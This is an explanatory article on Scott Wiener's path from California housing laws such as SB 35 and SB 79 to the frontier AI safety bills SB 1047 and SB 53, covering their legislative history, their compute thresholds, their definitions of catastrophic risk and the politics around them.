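# Scott Wiener's path from housing law to the AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53

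## Who is Scott Wiener, and what are SB 1047 and SB 53?

Scott Wiener (born May 11, 1970) is a Democratic politician from San Francisco who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, two California bills on the safety of the most powerful AI systems. He grew up in New Jersey, earned degrees from Duke and Harvard Law School, and moved to San Francisco in 1997. He practiced law for 15 years, part of that time as a deputy city attorney, according to CBS News' *San Francisco state Sen. Scott Wiener announces 2026 run* (2025). He joined the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, in January 2011 and the California State Senate in December 2016. He had written more than 100 state laws on housing, drug prices, LGBTQ+ rights and other subjects when he was elected to Congress in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). He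 beat the candidate endorsed by Nancy Pelosi, whose seat he will take over in January 2027.

SB 1047 ("SB" stands for Senate Bill) would have required developers of the largest AI models to test whether the models could cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and to follow a written plan, called a safety and security protocol, for preventing such harm. The state attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

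SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employee whistleblowers. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

In September 2023, Wiener published an outline, SB 294. It was an "intent bill", which sets out what the legislature means to do before the full text exists. Wiener's office explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that lawmakers use such bills to collect reactions. Wiener reasoned that people respond best once you "put legislative text in print". The full text followed five months later as SB 1047.

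The main dates, taken for SB 1047 largely from FastDemocracy's page on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) (the bill's formal name) and for SB 53 from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, are these:

- September 2023: Wiener publishes SB 294, the outline.
- February 7, 2024: He introduces SB 1047.
- May 21, 2024: The Senate passes SB 1047.
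- August 28, 2024: The Assembly passes an amended version.
- August 29, 2024: The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, and the bill goes to the governor.
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- January 7, 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- September 2025: The legislature passes SB 53.
- September 29, 2025: SB 53 becomes law, a year to the day after the veto.

### How a California bill becomes law

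California's legislature has two houses, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. Anyone can suggest an idea for a bill, but a member of one house has to take it up and become the bill's author. The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* sets out the steps. The legislature's lawyers draft the bill, the author introduces it, and no one may act on it for 30 days unless it is the budget bill. A rules committee then assigns it to a policy committee that handles its subject. A bill that would cost the state money must also pass an appropriations committee.

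At each hearing the author presents the bill, and supporters and opponents testify. The committee can pass it, pass it with changes, set it aside or vote it down. Most rewriting happens at this stage. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* distinguishes amendments that the author proposes from "hostile" ones, which another member proposes and the author opposes. A bill that passes its committees goes to the full house, where an ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly.

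The bill then goes through the same procedure in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes, a step called concurrence. If it refuses, three members from each house negotiate a common version.

SB 1047 went through every stage except that last negotiation. The Senate first passed it 32 to 1, according to the analysis of *SB 1047* (2024) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill on June 18. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee approved it on July 2, according to the law firm Foley (2024). The Assembly floor vote was much closer, at 49 to 15 according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, though FastDemocracy's record lists 48 votes in favor. The Senate concurred the next day, 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*,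 also from Wiener's office.

A bill that passes both houses goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it, or let it become law unsigned. He normally has 12 days to decide, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*, but he has longer for bills that arrive at the end of a session. The deadline for SB 1047 was September 30, as Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, and Newsom acted one day before it.

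The legislature can override a veto within 60 days with a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047's final vote exceeded that threshold in the Senate but was five or six votes short in the Assembly, and the veto stood.

### Why Wiener is the author and not the sponsor

In California's terminology, Wiener authored the two bills, though people often say he "sponsored" them. Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, traces the confusion to a difference in usage. In Congress, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill, while in California that person is the author, and the sponsor is whoever brought the idea or the language to the legislator. Even the State Capitol Museum uses "sponsor" in the congressional sense, for the legislator who introduces a bill.

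The Senate's glossary defines a sponsor a little more loosely than Micheli does, as the legislator, private individual or group who develops a measure and argues for its passage, so a legislator could in principle be both author and sponsor. For SB 1047, the roles were separate. The press release on its final vote lists three senators as coauthors and three outside groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI; Encode Justice, a youth organization concerned with AI policy; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against the concentration of economic power. The same groups were already involved on the day Wiener introduced the bill.

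Calling Wiener the sponsor misuses a technical term and hides the fact that the bill had outside sponsors, including an organization that exists to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

### What counts as a frontier model

Both bills are about frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The term came from industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, used it for large models that go beyond the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can do a wide variety of tasks. The law firm Akin quoted this definition in *California Senate Bill 294* (2023) because Wiener's outline offered none. The definition does not work as a rule for companies because the most advanced existing models keep changing, so a developer could not tell whether next year's model would fall under the law.

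Legislators therefore looked for something they could count, and settled on computation. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little as the model works through its data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and the total number of operations in the training run is usually called "compute". The developer has to budget for compute in advance, since it determines how many chips to rent or buy and for how long.

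Both bills set a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The smallest machine that SB 1047 would have classed as a "computing cluster", one capable of 10^20 operations a second, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold at its theoretical maximum speed. When Wiener introduced SB 1047, his office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that a model past the threshold would cost over $100 million to train and would be "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today".

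One argument for measuring compute is that models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. The release on SB 294 cited an analysis in which the computation behind the largest systems had doubled every 3.4 months for much of the previous decade, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Wiener's office gave this growth as a reason to expect sudden new abilities. Another argument is practical. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and lists three criteria for them: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two but less well on the third, because outsiders mostly have to estimate how much a company has used unless the company or its cloud provider tells them.

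The obvious objection to a compute threshold is that it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. It could miss a dangerous model built with better methods and cover a harmless one built inefficiently. As Foley noted, Newsom's concerns in vetoing SB 1047 included the bill's coverage. The findings in SB 53 partly support the objection, stating that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

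Both bills combined a compute threshold with a dollar threshold, which was based on training cost in SB 1047 and on the developer's revenue in SB 53. Under the final text of SB 1047, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model above the compute threshold was covered only if that computation also cost more than $100 million at market prices. A model of the same size could therefore have fallen outside the law as computation got cheaper. (Someone who retrained a covered model could also be covered, at a lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.) SB 53 counts any general-purpose model above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, as a frontier model, whatever it cost to train. But its heavier duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI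 safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies meet that definition, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

### What the bills mean by catastrophic risk

SB 53 addresses rare events that kill or injure many people at once or do enormous damage. Most arguments about AI and the law concern harms that are already common, such as biased decisions, misinformation or the misuse of personal data. The law firm Goodwin points out in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that SB 53 leaves those harms to other laws.

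The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere.

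To meet the definition, the harm must come from a "single incident". If a chatbot's bad medical advice seriously harmed sixty people in sixty different homes over a year, the definition would not cover it. It would cover a case in which a model coached one person through the release of a nerve agent and sixty people were hurt in an afternoon.

SB 1047 used a different term, "critical harm". Its definition included "mass casualties" without giving a number, set a damage threshold of $500 million for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for crimes by poorly supervised models, and ended with a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 has no catch-all. Its casualty threshold also changed during drafting. An analysis of a 2025 version for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection puts it at more than 100 people, twice the number in the final law. Any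 such figure is somewhat arbitrary, but a company that must publish its assessments of catastrophic risk needs a clear definition of the term.

### An unlikely opponent for Silicon Valley

Wiener made his name on zoning, a very different subject from bioweapons and runaway software. He wanted to remove rules that stopped people from building housing, and technology companies were his allies. He kept courting them when he turned to AI. The Los Angeles Times describes him as pushing for AI regulation while seeking support from wealthy tech leaders, some of whom backed his run for Congress.

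He also presented SB 1047 as a modest measure. In an interview with NPR (2024) he called it a "light touch" that would apply to companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI and leave startups alone. But Silicon Valley leaders warned that the bill would stifle the American AI boom, and the campaign against it was fierce, as Zeff (2025) recalled in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. Technology companies had counted Wiener as a friend on housing, but many of their investors fought SB 1047 harder than any other AI bill. After Newsom's veto, a San Francisco "hacker house", a shared home for AI programmers, held a party to celebrate.

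## What had he done on housing and technology before AI?

Wiener worked mainly on housing for more than a decade before he turned to AI. He told Mother Jones that he looks for ways to improve people's lives "in areas that others aren't working on", and few others were working on housing policy when he entered city politics. California is short of 2.5 million homes by the state's estimate and 3.5 million by the highest estimate. Zoning, the local rules on what people may build where, accounts for much of the shortage. In the 1970s Los Angeles had about 2.8 million people and zoning that allowed housing for 10.5 million. The city later cut that limit to 4.1 million, and 3.9 million people live there today.

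Even a builder whose plans followed the zoning rules often needed approval from local officials, who held public meetings where neighbors could object to the shadow a building would cast or the parking it would take up. Opponents who lost at that stage could sue under the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA), which requires a review of a project's environmental effects. Wiener's two best-known housing laws are SB 35, which restricts a city's power to refuse a building that its zoning allows, and SB 79, which overrides the zoning itself.

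### How SB 35 works

Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 35 on September 29, 2017, after votes of 47 to 27 in the Assembly and 23 to 14 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB35* (2017). The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 35* (2017), sets up this procedure:

1. The state gives every city and county a target for new homes at each income level. The city reports every year how many it has permitted, and the state housing department compares the total with the target.
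2. If the city has permitted too few, SB 35 applies there until the department's next determination. It also applies to a city that has sent in no report for two years running.
3. A developer can then apply to put up a building of two or more homes on urban land already zoned for housing. If the city is short of market-rate homes, a project of more than ten units must reserve 10 percent of them for households earning less than 80 percent of the area's median income. If the city is short of affordable homes, the share is 50 percent. If it is short of both, the developer chooses.
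4. The city has 60 days (90 for a project of more than 150 homes) to explain in writing which of its standards the project violates. If it misses the deadline, the project counts as compliant. Any design review has to end within 90 days, or 180 for the larger projects.
5. The city must approve a project that complies, and CEQA does not apply.

Only "objective" standards count, meaning those that an official can check without personal judgment. A city can turn down an SB 35 project for exceeding a 50-foot height limit, but not for failing to suit the character of the neighborhood. Manji and Finnigan (2023), in *Streamlining Multifamily Housing Production in California*, call this "ministerial" approval, in which the official works through a list and has no discretion. CEQA covers decisions that involve discretion, so the change also removes a common ground for lawsuits.

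The law originally excluded the whole coastal zone, along with wetlands, prime farmland and most areas of very high fire risk. Developers can't use it to demolish rent-controlled homes or any home where tenants have lived in the past ten years. Projects of more than ten homes must pay construction workers the prevailing wage. Many larger projects that are not fully affordable must also use a "skilled and trained" workforce, which usually means union members.

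In 2023 the state found only 7 percent of localities making enough progress toward their housing targets, according to Nossaman's *California Releases Annual Report of Localities* (2023). Developers proposed 18,215 homes in 156 projects under the law between 2018 and 2021, nearly two-thirds of them fully affordable, according to a study by the Terner Center, a housing institute at UC Berkeley, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *A California housing law led to thousands of new homes, report says* (2023). *SB 423* (2023), a factsheet from California YIMBY, a group that lobbies for such laws, gives a later count of 19,783 homes in 177 projects. The Terner figure includes projects still waiting for approval, and even approved homes may not have been built.

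Approvals got faster under SB 35. In Los Angeles, the median time for 18 SB 35 projects was 2.7 months, compared with about seven months for 11 similar earlier projects, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reforms Spur Faster Housing Approvals in California* (2024). In San Francisco, the median was about four months, but the city had only one earlier project for comparison, which took more than a year.

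The Terner total averages about 4,600 homes a year. State officials wanted 2.5 million over eight years, or more than 310,000 a year, so SB 35 accounted for at most about 1.5 percent of the need, and that assumes none of those homes would have been built without it. One reason the share is so small is that developers mostly use the law where the city already wants the housing. Manji and Finnigan found that local governments use SB 35 to deflect public opposition, while developers avoid invoking it against hostile officials whose goodwill and funding they may need later. Developers have occasionally used it to overcome a city's resistance. Burbank's city council appointed itself the design review board for a townhouse project and rejected it, then approved a modified version in 2022 after a lawsuit and a notice of violation from the state.

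Wiener responded to the modest numbers by saying that "every single law always starts out slow" because people need time to learn how to use it. He also expanded SB 35 through SB 423, a 2023 law that extended it by ten years to 2036, applied it to parts of the coast and relaxed its workforce rule.

### Three attempts at apartments near transit

SB 35 does not help a builder who wants to put apartments where the zoning allows only single-family houses. Brian Hanlon, a founder of the YIMBY movement, wrote a memo proposing that the state legalize denser housing near major transit stations. In 2017 he took it to two state senators at once, not knowing that advocates are supposed to try one at a time. Nancy Skinner of Berkeley was busy with another bill, but Wiener, who had been in the Senate for only a few months, agreed to take up the proposal.

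The result was SB 827, which he introduced in January 2018. It would have made cities allow apartment buildings near train stations and well-served bus stops, covering about 96 percent of the land in San Francisco and half the single-family homes in Los Angeles. More than 100 Bay Area technology executives signed a letter supporting it. The mayor of Berkeley called it a declaration of war. Wiener added protections against the demolition of existing homes, then lowered the maximum height to about four or five stories and excluded areas around bus stops that lacked frequent service outside rush hour. The bill still died in its first committee in April, with four votes for and six against.

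He tried again with SB 50, introduced in December 2018. He exempted counties with fewer than 600,000 people from the main transit provisions, a compromise with a senator from Marin, the wealthy county north of San Francisco. But he also broadened the bill to allow buildings of up to four homes across the state. The chair of the Senate's appropriations committee held it back for the rest of 2019. In January 2020 Wiener offered to exempt cities from the state's zoning if they met their housing targets by other means, and the Senate's leader got the bill past the committee to a floor vote. It received 18 of the 21 votes it needed, with 15 against.

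Parts of the idea became law in milder forms. *Senator Wiener’s Work on Transportation & Housing*, from his office, lists SB 10 (2021), which lets cities use a faster process to rezone for ten-unit buildings, and SB 9 (2021), which he co-authored and which allows up to four homes on a single-family lot. His 2018 bill SB 828 changed how the state and regional bodies set each city's housing target, which matters because missing that target triggers SB 35. The defeats may have helped other legislators. Skinner told Mother Jones that no one paid much attention to her bills on backyard cottages while Wiener was proposing towers next door. Permits have since been issued for more than 80,000 of those cottages statewide.

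When Hanlon suggested another attempt in 2024, Wiener was skeptical at first. He went ahead because the legislature had many new members, housing costs had risen further, and Los Angeles had built more transit. SB 79, which he introduced in January 2025, requires cities to allow apartment buildings within half a mile of rail stations and stops on dedicated bus lanes. The maximum height ranges from five stories at the edge of a light-rail zone to nine beside the busiest stations.

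Wiener made concessions to almost everyone who could block it:

- He added labor protections to keep the construction unions from opposing the bill.
- He exempted counties with fewer than 16 qualifying stations, which again took out Marin.
- In cities of fewer than 35,000 people, he cut the zone from half a mile to a quarter.
- He restricted the demolition of rent-controlled homes and required developers to reserve 7 to 13 percent of new homes for poorer households, depending on how low their incomes are.

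The tenant protections won over two committee chairs who had voted no in the spring. The bill still got through four of its six committees by a single vote. The Senate first passed it 21 to 13 in June, and the Assembly passed it 43 to 19 on September 11, with two more votes than it needed. In the final Senate vote a day later, one supporter was out sick and another tried to withdraw her vote, which under the rules changed it to a no. Shannon Grove, a Republican from Bakersfield, then cast the 21st yes vote, and the bill passed 21 to 8. Newsom signed it on October 10, 2025.

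SB 79 covers a smaller area than SB 827, because ordinary bus stops no longer count and whole counties are exempt. But next to a station, it allows buildings about twice as tall as the final version of SB 827 did. Wiener told Mother Jones that when he makes such trades, he solves any problem he can without harming the policy, and sometimes accepts a limited harm that he can live with.

### The objections, and his reply

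City governments objected mainly to losing control. Los Angeles and San Francisco opposed SB 827, and 132 city councils passed resolutions against SB 79. Huntington Beach sued in 2019, arguing that SB 35 violated its constitutional authority over zoning, and lost two years later. In the SB 827 debate, Wiener replied that the state already sets basic standards in education and health care and lets local governments work within them. He thought housing should be treated the same way, because when one city refuses to build, costs rise in the cities around it.

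Tenant groups feared that new market-rate buildings would raise land values in poor neighborhoods and drive out residents. Aaron Peskin, who spent almost 20 years on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, argues that low interest rates, a strong economy and public money get housing built, and that Wiener's laws have not amounted to "a hill of beans". Wiener points to the affordable homes proposed under SB 35. He has also backed tenant protections alongside construction, co-authoring California's statewide cap on rent increases.

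The evidence partly supports both sides. Mother Jones cites a 2023 research review which found that looser zoning produces more homes in the long run and may lower rents, but also tends to raise property values. Peskin is right that SB 35's direct contribution has been small. A 2025 CalMatters commentary discusses a new way of counting homes, based largely on postal addresses, that might reveal effects the usual statistics miss. SB 79 took effect only in July 2026, and Wiener expects it to take years to make a measurable difference. Palo Alto received nine applications in the first two weeks, while Los Angeles used an option in the law to delay most of the change until after 2030.

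### A "very pro-tech" legislator

In July 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked Wiener why he was working on AI. He called himself "very pro-tech" and mentioned his support for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing particular websites. He had written California's 2018 net neutrality law, as Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat* (2025) notes.

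Among technology companies, that law mainly regulates broadband providers. It benefits websites and startups, because providers can't charge them to deliver their traffic faster. Wiener tended to side with San Francisco's young companies on other questions too. As a supervisor he took a relaxed view of regulating Uber and Airbnb, and his campaigns drew large donations from people in technology and real estate.

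The net neutrality law is also his standard example of why states should act when Congress does not. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and the law, Wiener said that the Federal Communications Commission under Ajit Pai tried to abolish the federal net neutrality rules and forbid states to write their own, and that a court threw out the ban on state rules (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). Seven years after California passed its law, there was still no federal one, although he put public support at about 90 percent. He said the same of data privacy, on which California also legislated in 2018.

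Wiener objects to federal officials who want to block state rules without replacing them, though he doesn't dispute that Congress can take over a field and exclude the states. He told Piper that data privacy had also taught him that governments tend to act on technology only after an obvious problem has become entrenched. Opponents of the privacy law had warned that it would destroy innovation and drive companies out of California, he said, so he gave the same warnings about SB 1047 less weight.

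### Soda warnings and carbon reports

Wiener had also tried twice to make companies tell the public about the harm their products or operations might cause. As a supervisor, he passed a city law requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks. San Francisco eventually repealed it because, he told Frazier and colleagues, it was "losing in court". In the state Senate, he wrote a law requiring large corporations to disclose their carbon emissions. The Chamber of Commerce argued that this law violated companies' freedom of speech by forcing them to publish data. Wiener said in October 2025 that the courts had rejected that argument and the state was putting the law into effect.

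Both disputes concern what American lawyers call compelled speech. Under *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court decision from the 1980s, a government can generally require a business to disclose information that is "factual and uncontroversial". A law requiring a warning label is legally riskier than one requiring an emissions report, which contains the company's own figures, because the company has to print the government's message in its own advertisement and can argue that the message is disputed. Wiener thinks judges have gone much too far in protecting corporate speech, and he compares his disclosure laws to the financial filings that listed companies have long had to make.

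SB 53 is closer to the carbon law than to the soda warnings because a developer has to publish its own safety policy, and the state does not dictate what the policy concludes. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and one of the podcast's hosts, suggested that this would help the law survive a challenge under *Zauderer*.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Wiener's most recognizable habit is persistence. He spent almost eight years getting from SB 827 to SB 79, and he introduced SB 53 little more than three months after the veto of SB 1047. But he made different concessions in the two cases. SB 79 kept the central mechanism of SB 827, a state minimum for building heights near transit, but applied it in fewer places. SB 53 dropped the central mechanism of SB 1047, which Wiener described as a liability law. He described SB 53 as largely a transparency law.

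The difference probably has to do with who blocked the bills. The early transit bills failed because they lacked votes in the legislature, and Wiener could win votes a few at a time by exempting a county or adding a clause for the unions. SB 1047 passed the legislature but the governor vetoed it, and a concession like exempting Marin County could not have changed that.

On AI, as on housing, Wiener is willing to have the state act where another government has failed. California can override its own cities on housing, and the Huntington Beach case suggests that they have little legal defense, but on AI Congress can override California. Wiener argued for SB 827 on the grounds that housing is too important to the whole state to leave to each city, and one could say by the same reasoning that frontier AI is too important to the whole country to leave to each state. Rozenshtein made a similar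 point when he said that how a company builds its next model affects Minnesotans as much as Californians. Wiener largely agreed, and said that a working federal government would be ideal and 50 different sets of rules would not. He defends acting anyway on the grounds that Congress has passed no significant regulation of technology since the 1990s, an argument that would lose its force if Congress passed a serious law.

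Wiener's housing and AI laws both rely on disclosure. Under SB 35, cities send the state annual reports, and a city that stops reporting loses the power to refuse qualifying projects. SB 53 also depends on information that only the regulated company has, but a company that publishes a weak safety policy faces no comparable penalty. Wiener expects much of the pressure on companies to come from embarrassment.

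The comparison fails on the most basic point because SB 35 and SB 79 put duties on cities so that private companies can build more, while SB 1047 and SB 53 put duties on AI companies. The housing laws do impose conditions on builders, such as wage rules and affordable units, but a developer who dislikes the conditions can go through the ordinary local process instead. A large AI developer that does business in California has no such alternative. A technology investor could therefore consistently support all of Wiener's housing bills and oppose both of his AI bills.

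SB 35 and SB 1047 also differ in how much they leave to judgment. SB 35 is based on the idea that officials with discretion will misuse it, so it allows only standards that a housing developer can check before applying. SB 1047 would have depended on whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk", and Piper told Wiener that many people in Silicon Valley did not trust anyone to decide what that meant. He replied that AI developers could already be sued for negligence, where the question is whether they acted reasonably, and that only the attorney general could sue under his bill. His answer was fair as a point of law, but SB 1047 could not offer AI developers the certainty that builders had under SB 35, when they could find out in advance whether the city had to approve a project.

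## Why did he take up AI safety?

Wiener's district, rather than his housing record, helps explain why he turned to AI. According to his ActBlue fundraising page, the 11th Senate District covers San Francisco, neighboring Daly City, Colma and Broadmoor, and parts of South San Francisco. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of frontier models, are based in San Francisco. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* noted in 2024 that Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, is also based there. Google and Meta are farther south, outside the district.

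### How large the industry was, and is

By November 2023, two months after Wiener published his outline, San Francisco was advertising itself as the "AI Capital of the World." Companies based there accounted for 22 percent of the country's AI job postings, more than the next two cities combined, according to the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco's Leadership as AI Capital of the World on Display*. AI companies occupied 3.4 million square feet of office space, 50 percent more than a year earlier, and OpenAI had signed the city's largest office lease in five years.

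By August 2026 AI companies had 8.5 million square feet of offices in San Francisco, about a tenth of the city's total, according to the property firm JLL, cited in CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco's Office Market* (2026). In 2022 there were 23 such companies with 1.1 million square feet, and now there are about 413, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Companies Now Account for 10% of San Francisco's Office Space* (2026). The city's own figures imply about 2.3 million square feet in 2022, probably because the two counts define an AI company differently. OpenAI is now the city's second-largest office tenant and Anthropic the fourth, according to Fortune (2026).

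Investment is even more concentrated. In 2023 the city said it had raised almost twice as much AI funding since 2018 as the next largest market outside the Bay Area. PwC's *Markets to Watch* reports that San Francisco companies took in about $281.5 billion of venture capital in the first three quarters of 2026, nearly all of it for AI, and puts the city's share of the world's AI venture funding at 54 percent.

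The job numbers are much less impressive. *Tech, Science, Social Media Jobs in San Francisco & Silicon Valley Plunge* (Richter, 2026) notes that official statistics have no category for AI. The "information" sector, which includes many of the technology companies, lost 28,900 jobs, or 22 percent, in San Francisco and neighboring San Mateo County between August 2022 and August 2026. Across the Bay Area, postings for AI-focused computing jobs have risen 37 percent since 2022, while demand for software engineers has fallen 42 percent, according to *San Francisco Is Booming Again* (Shibu, 2026). The Chinese-language World Journal's *舊金山AI領域蓬勃發展 但科技職位大減、就業放緩明顯* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together had fewer than 10,000 employees in January 2026. The people who build frontier models are therefore a small part of Wiener's electorate, but he could meet them easily, as few other legislators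 could.

### Dinners and "AI salons"

In October 2025, Wiener gave Frazier and colleagues his fullest account of how he took up AI safety. He said that people he respected and trusted, some at AI labs and some startup founders, had asked him to talk about the subject. He went to a series of dinners and informal evening discussions, where people described the promise of their work and the risks they saw. They worried that too little was being done about those risks and that everyone was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs. They wanted to explore a policy, and SB 1047 came out of those conversations.

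He had told Piper much the same story in July 2024, dating the start to early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The two versions differ slightly on who began the conversations. He told Piper that he started talking with technologists and holding salons and dinners, while in the later version the technologists came to him. The other published accounts do not settle whether he went looking for an issue or somebody recruited him.

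The part about pledges probably comes from later in the conversations. The best-known pledges, the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House, date from July 2023, after the first dinners.

Wiener attended a series of salons in San Francisco in 2023 with "young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers", Cade Metz and Cecilia Kang reported in The New York Times in August 2024 (republished by the NZ Herald). Metz and Kang did not name the other participants, and neither did Wiener in his interviews with Piper and with Frazier and colleagues.

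The earliest names come from the September 2023 press release on SB 294, in which Senator Scott Wiener's office said it had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control. Its founder, Paul Christiano, argued that labs could remove most of the risk at little cost by adopting clear policies for spotting and responding to early signs of dangerous capabilities. SB 294 proposed requiring plans of roughly that kind. The release also quoted praise from Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future effects of AI, and from Roy Bahat, the head of the investment fund Bloomberg Beta. It does not mention any of the three attending a dinner or a salon.

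Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalled after the veto that somebody had asked a woman he knew to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out what to say on the drive to his office. A few months later she heard that the senator had taken her words to heart and was thinking about how he could help. This is a single second-hand account. Alexander was not at the meeting, he gives neither her name nor a date, and she heard only from somebody else that she had had any effect. After quoting the Times on the salons, he adds that the bill can't have been entirely her doing. At most, the story suggests that people worried about AI were briefing Wiener in his office as well as over dinner.

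### The reasons he gives

Wiener's first reason is that no one could hold the labs to the promises they had made. In Semafor's *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* in February 2024, he said regulation was necessary because outsiders do not know exactly what the companies are doing. He said some labs took safety very seriously and others perhaps less so. He mentioned concern that one large corporation's safety measures had been inadequate, but would not name the company. A common standard would also help the labs, he said, because they would know what the state expected of them.

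That summer, Wiener answered his opponents by citing the AI companies' own promises. He wrote to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator that AI labs had already agreed to safety measures in the White House commitments, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. He told the Times that the chief executives of Meta, Google and OpenAI had all volunteered to test their models and that SB 1047 would have them do that.

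This understates the bill's effect. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue companies that violated it, whereas breaking a voluntary promise only embarrasses a company. Critics told the Times that they objected to this added liability. A lab could therefore have made its promise sincerely and still opposed the bill. But Wiener wanted a law because voluntary promises were weak, and the companies' opposition somewhat supported his case on that point.

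His second reason was that legislators had been too slow with earlier technologies. In the SB 294 release, he said it was a mistake to let social media spread so widely without first evaluating the risks, and that repeating it with AI would be "far more costly". The day before he unveiled the outline, he told TIME that government had previously failed to act "before it's potentially too late". He also gave data privacy as an example of this delay.

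He made the same argument to the Times in 2024, saying that lawmakers had waited for bad things to happen and then fretted about them, sometimes "when the horse was out of the barn".

The comparison with social media supports acting early, but it doesn't identify which dangers to act on. When politicians considered regulating social media, they could point to harms that had already happened. SB 1047 was about mass casualties that no AI system had caused. The Times reported that, according to studies by OpenAI and others over the previous year, the AI of the time was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. It also reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told Congress in 2023 that AI could soon help unskilled people carry out large-scale biological attacks. Wiener's case depended on taking Amodei's warning seriously despite the studies. This is reasonable if one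 expects models to improve quickly, as the people at his dinners presumably did, but someone who expected slow progress could agree with him about social media and still see no need for the bill.

Wiener told Piper that he was "not a doomer in any respect" and talked about cures for cancer and breakthroughs in clean energy. He said the bill was meant to reduce risk, since nobody could eliminate it.

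### Whether his constituents asked for it

Wiener, a legislator from San Francisco, might simply have been responding to his voters. He told Frazier and colleagues that throughout the previous two years, workers from AI labs and other technology companies had come up to him on the street to thank him. But most of that happened after he had published his outline, so it is better evidence of how people received his work than of why he began it.

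In the same interview, he said that AI does not resonate with people as much as housing, some health care issues or even climate. He said voters were excited about AI and "a little nervous". They worried about catastrophic risk, but also about discrimination by algorithms, the rapid destruction of jobs, and chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. SB 1047 dealt only with catastrophic risk. If Wiener had started from his constituents' everyday worries, he would more likely have written a bill about jobs or discrimination. Other legislators were writing bills on such subjects. KQED counted roughly 30 AI bills pending in Sacramento in 2024, and Wiener mentioned measures on algorithmic discrimination and nonconsensual AI-generated pornography.

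Most polls showed that the public favored SB 1047, but they were taken after Wiener introduced it. The constituents who mattered at the start were a few people in the industry who knew him or could get a meeting with him. Others in the industry were furious. When Piper remarked that the people who hated the bill all seemed to be in San Francisco, he replied that he was in some ways its best author, because he could talk to "unbelievably brilliant folks in tech", and in another way its worst, because many people in the city were unhappy with him.

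### Whether a small group persuaded him

Dean Ball, a technology policy writer who opposed SB 1047, argued in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* in August 2024 that effective altruists had influenced Wiener for years. Ball wrote that they had worked with Wiener on housing long before AI, and that one of their main funders had also given money to the YIMBY movement. He found it unsurprising that Wiener shared their position on AI.

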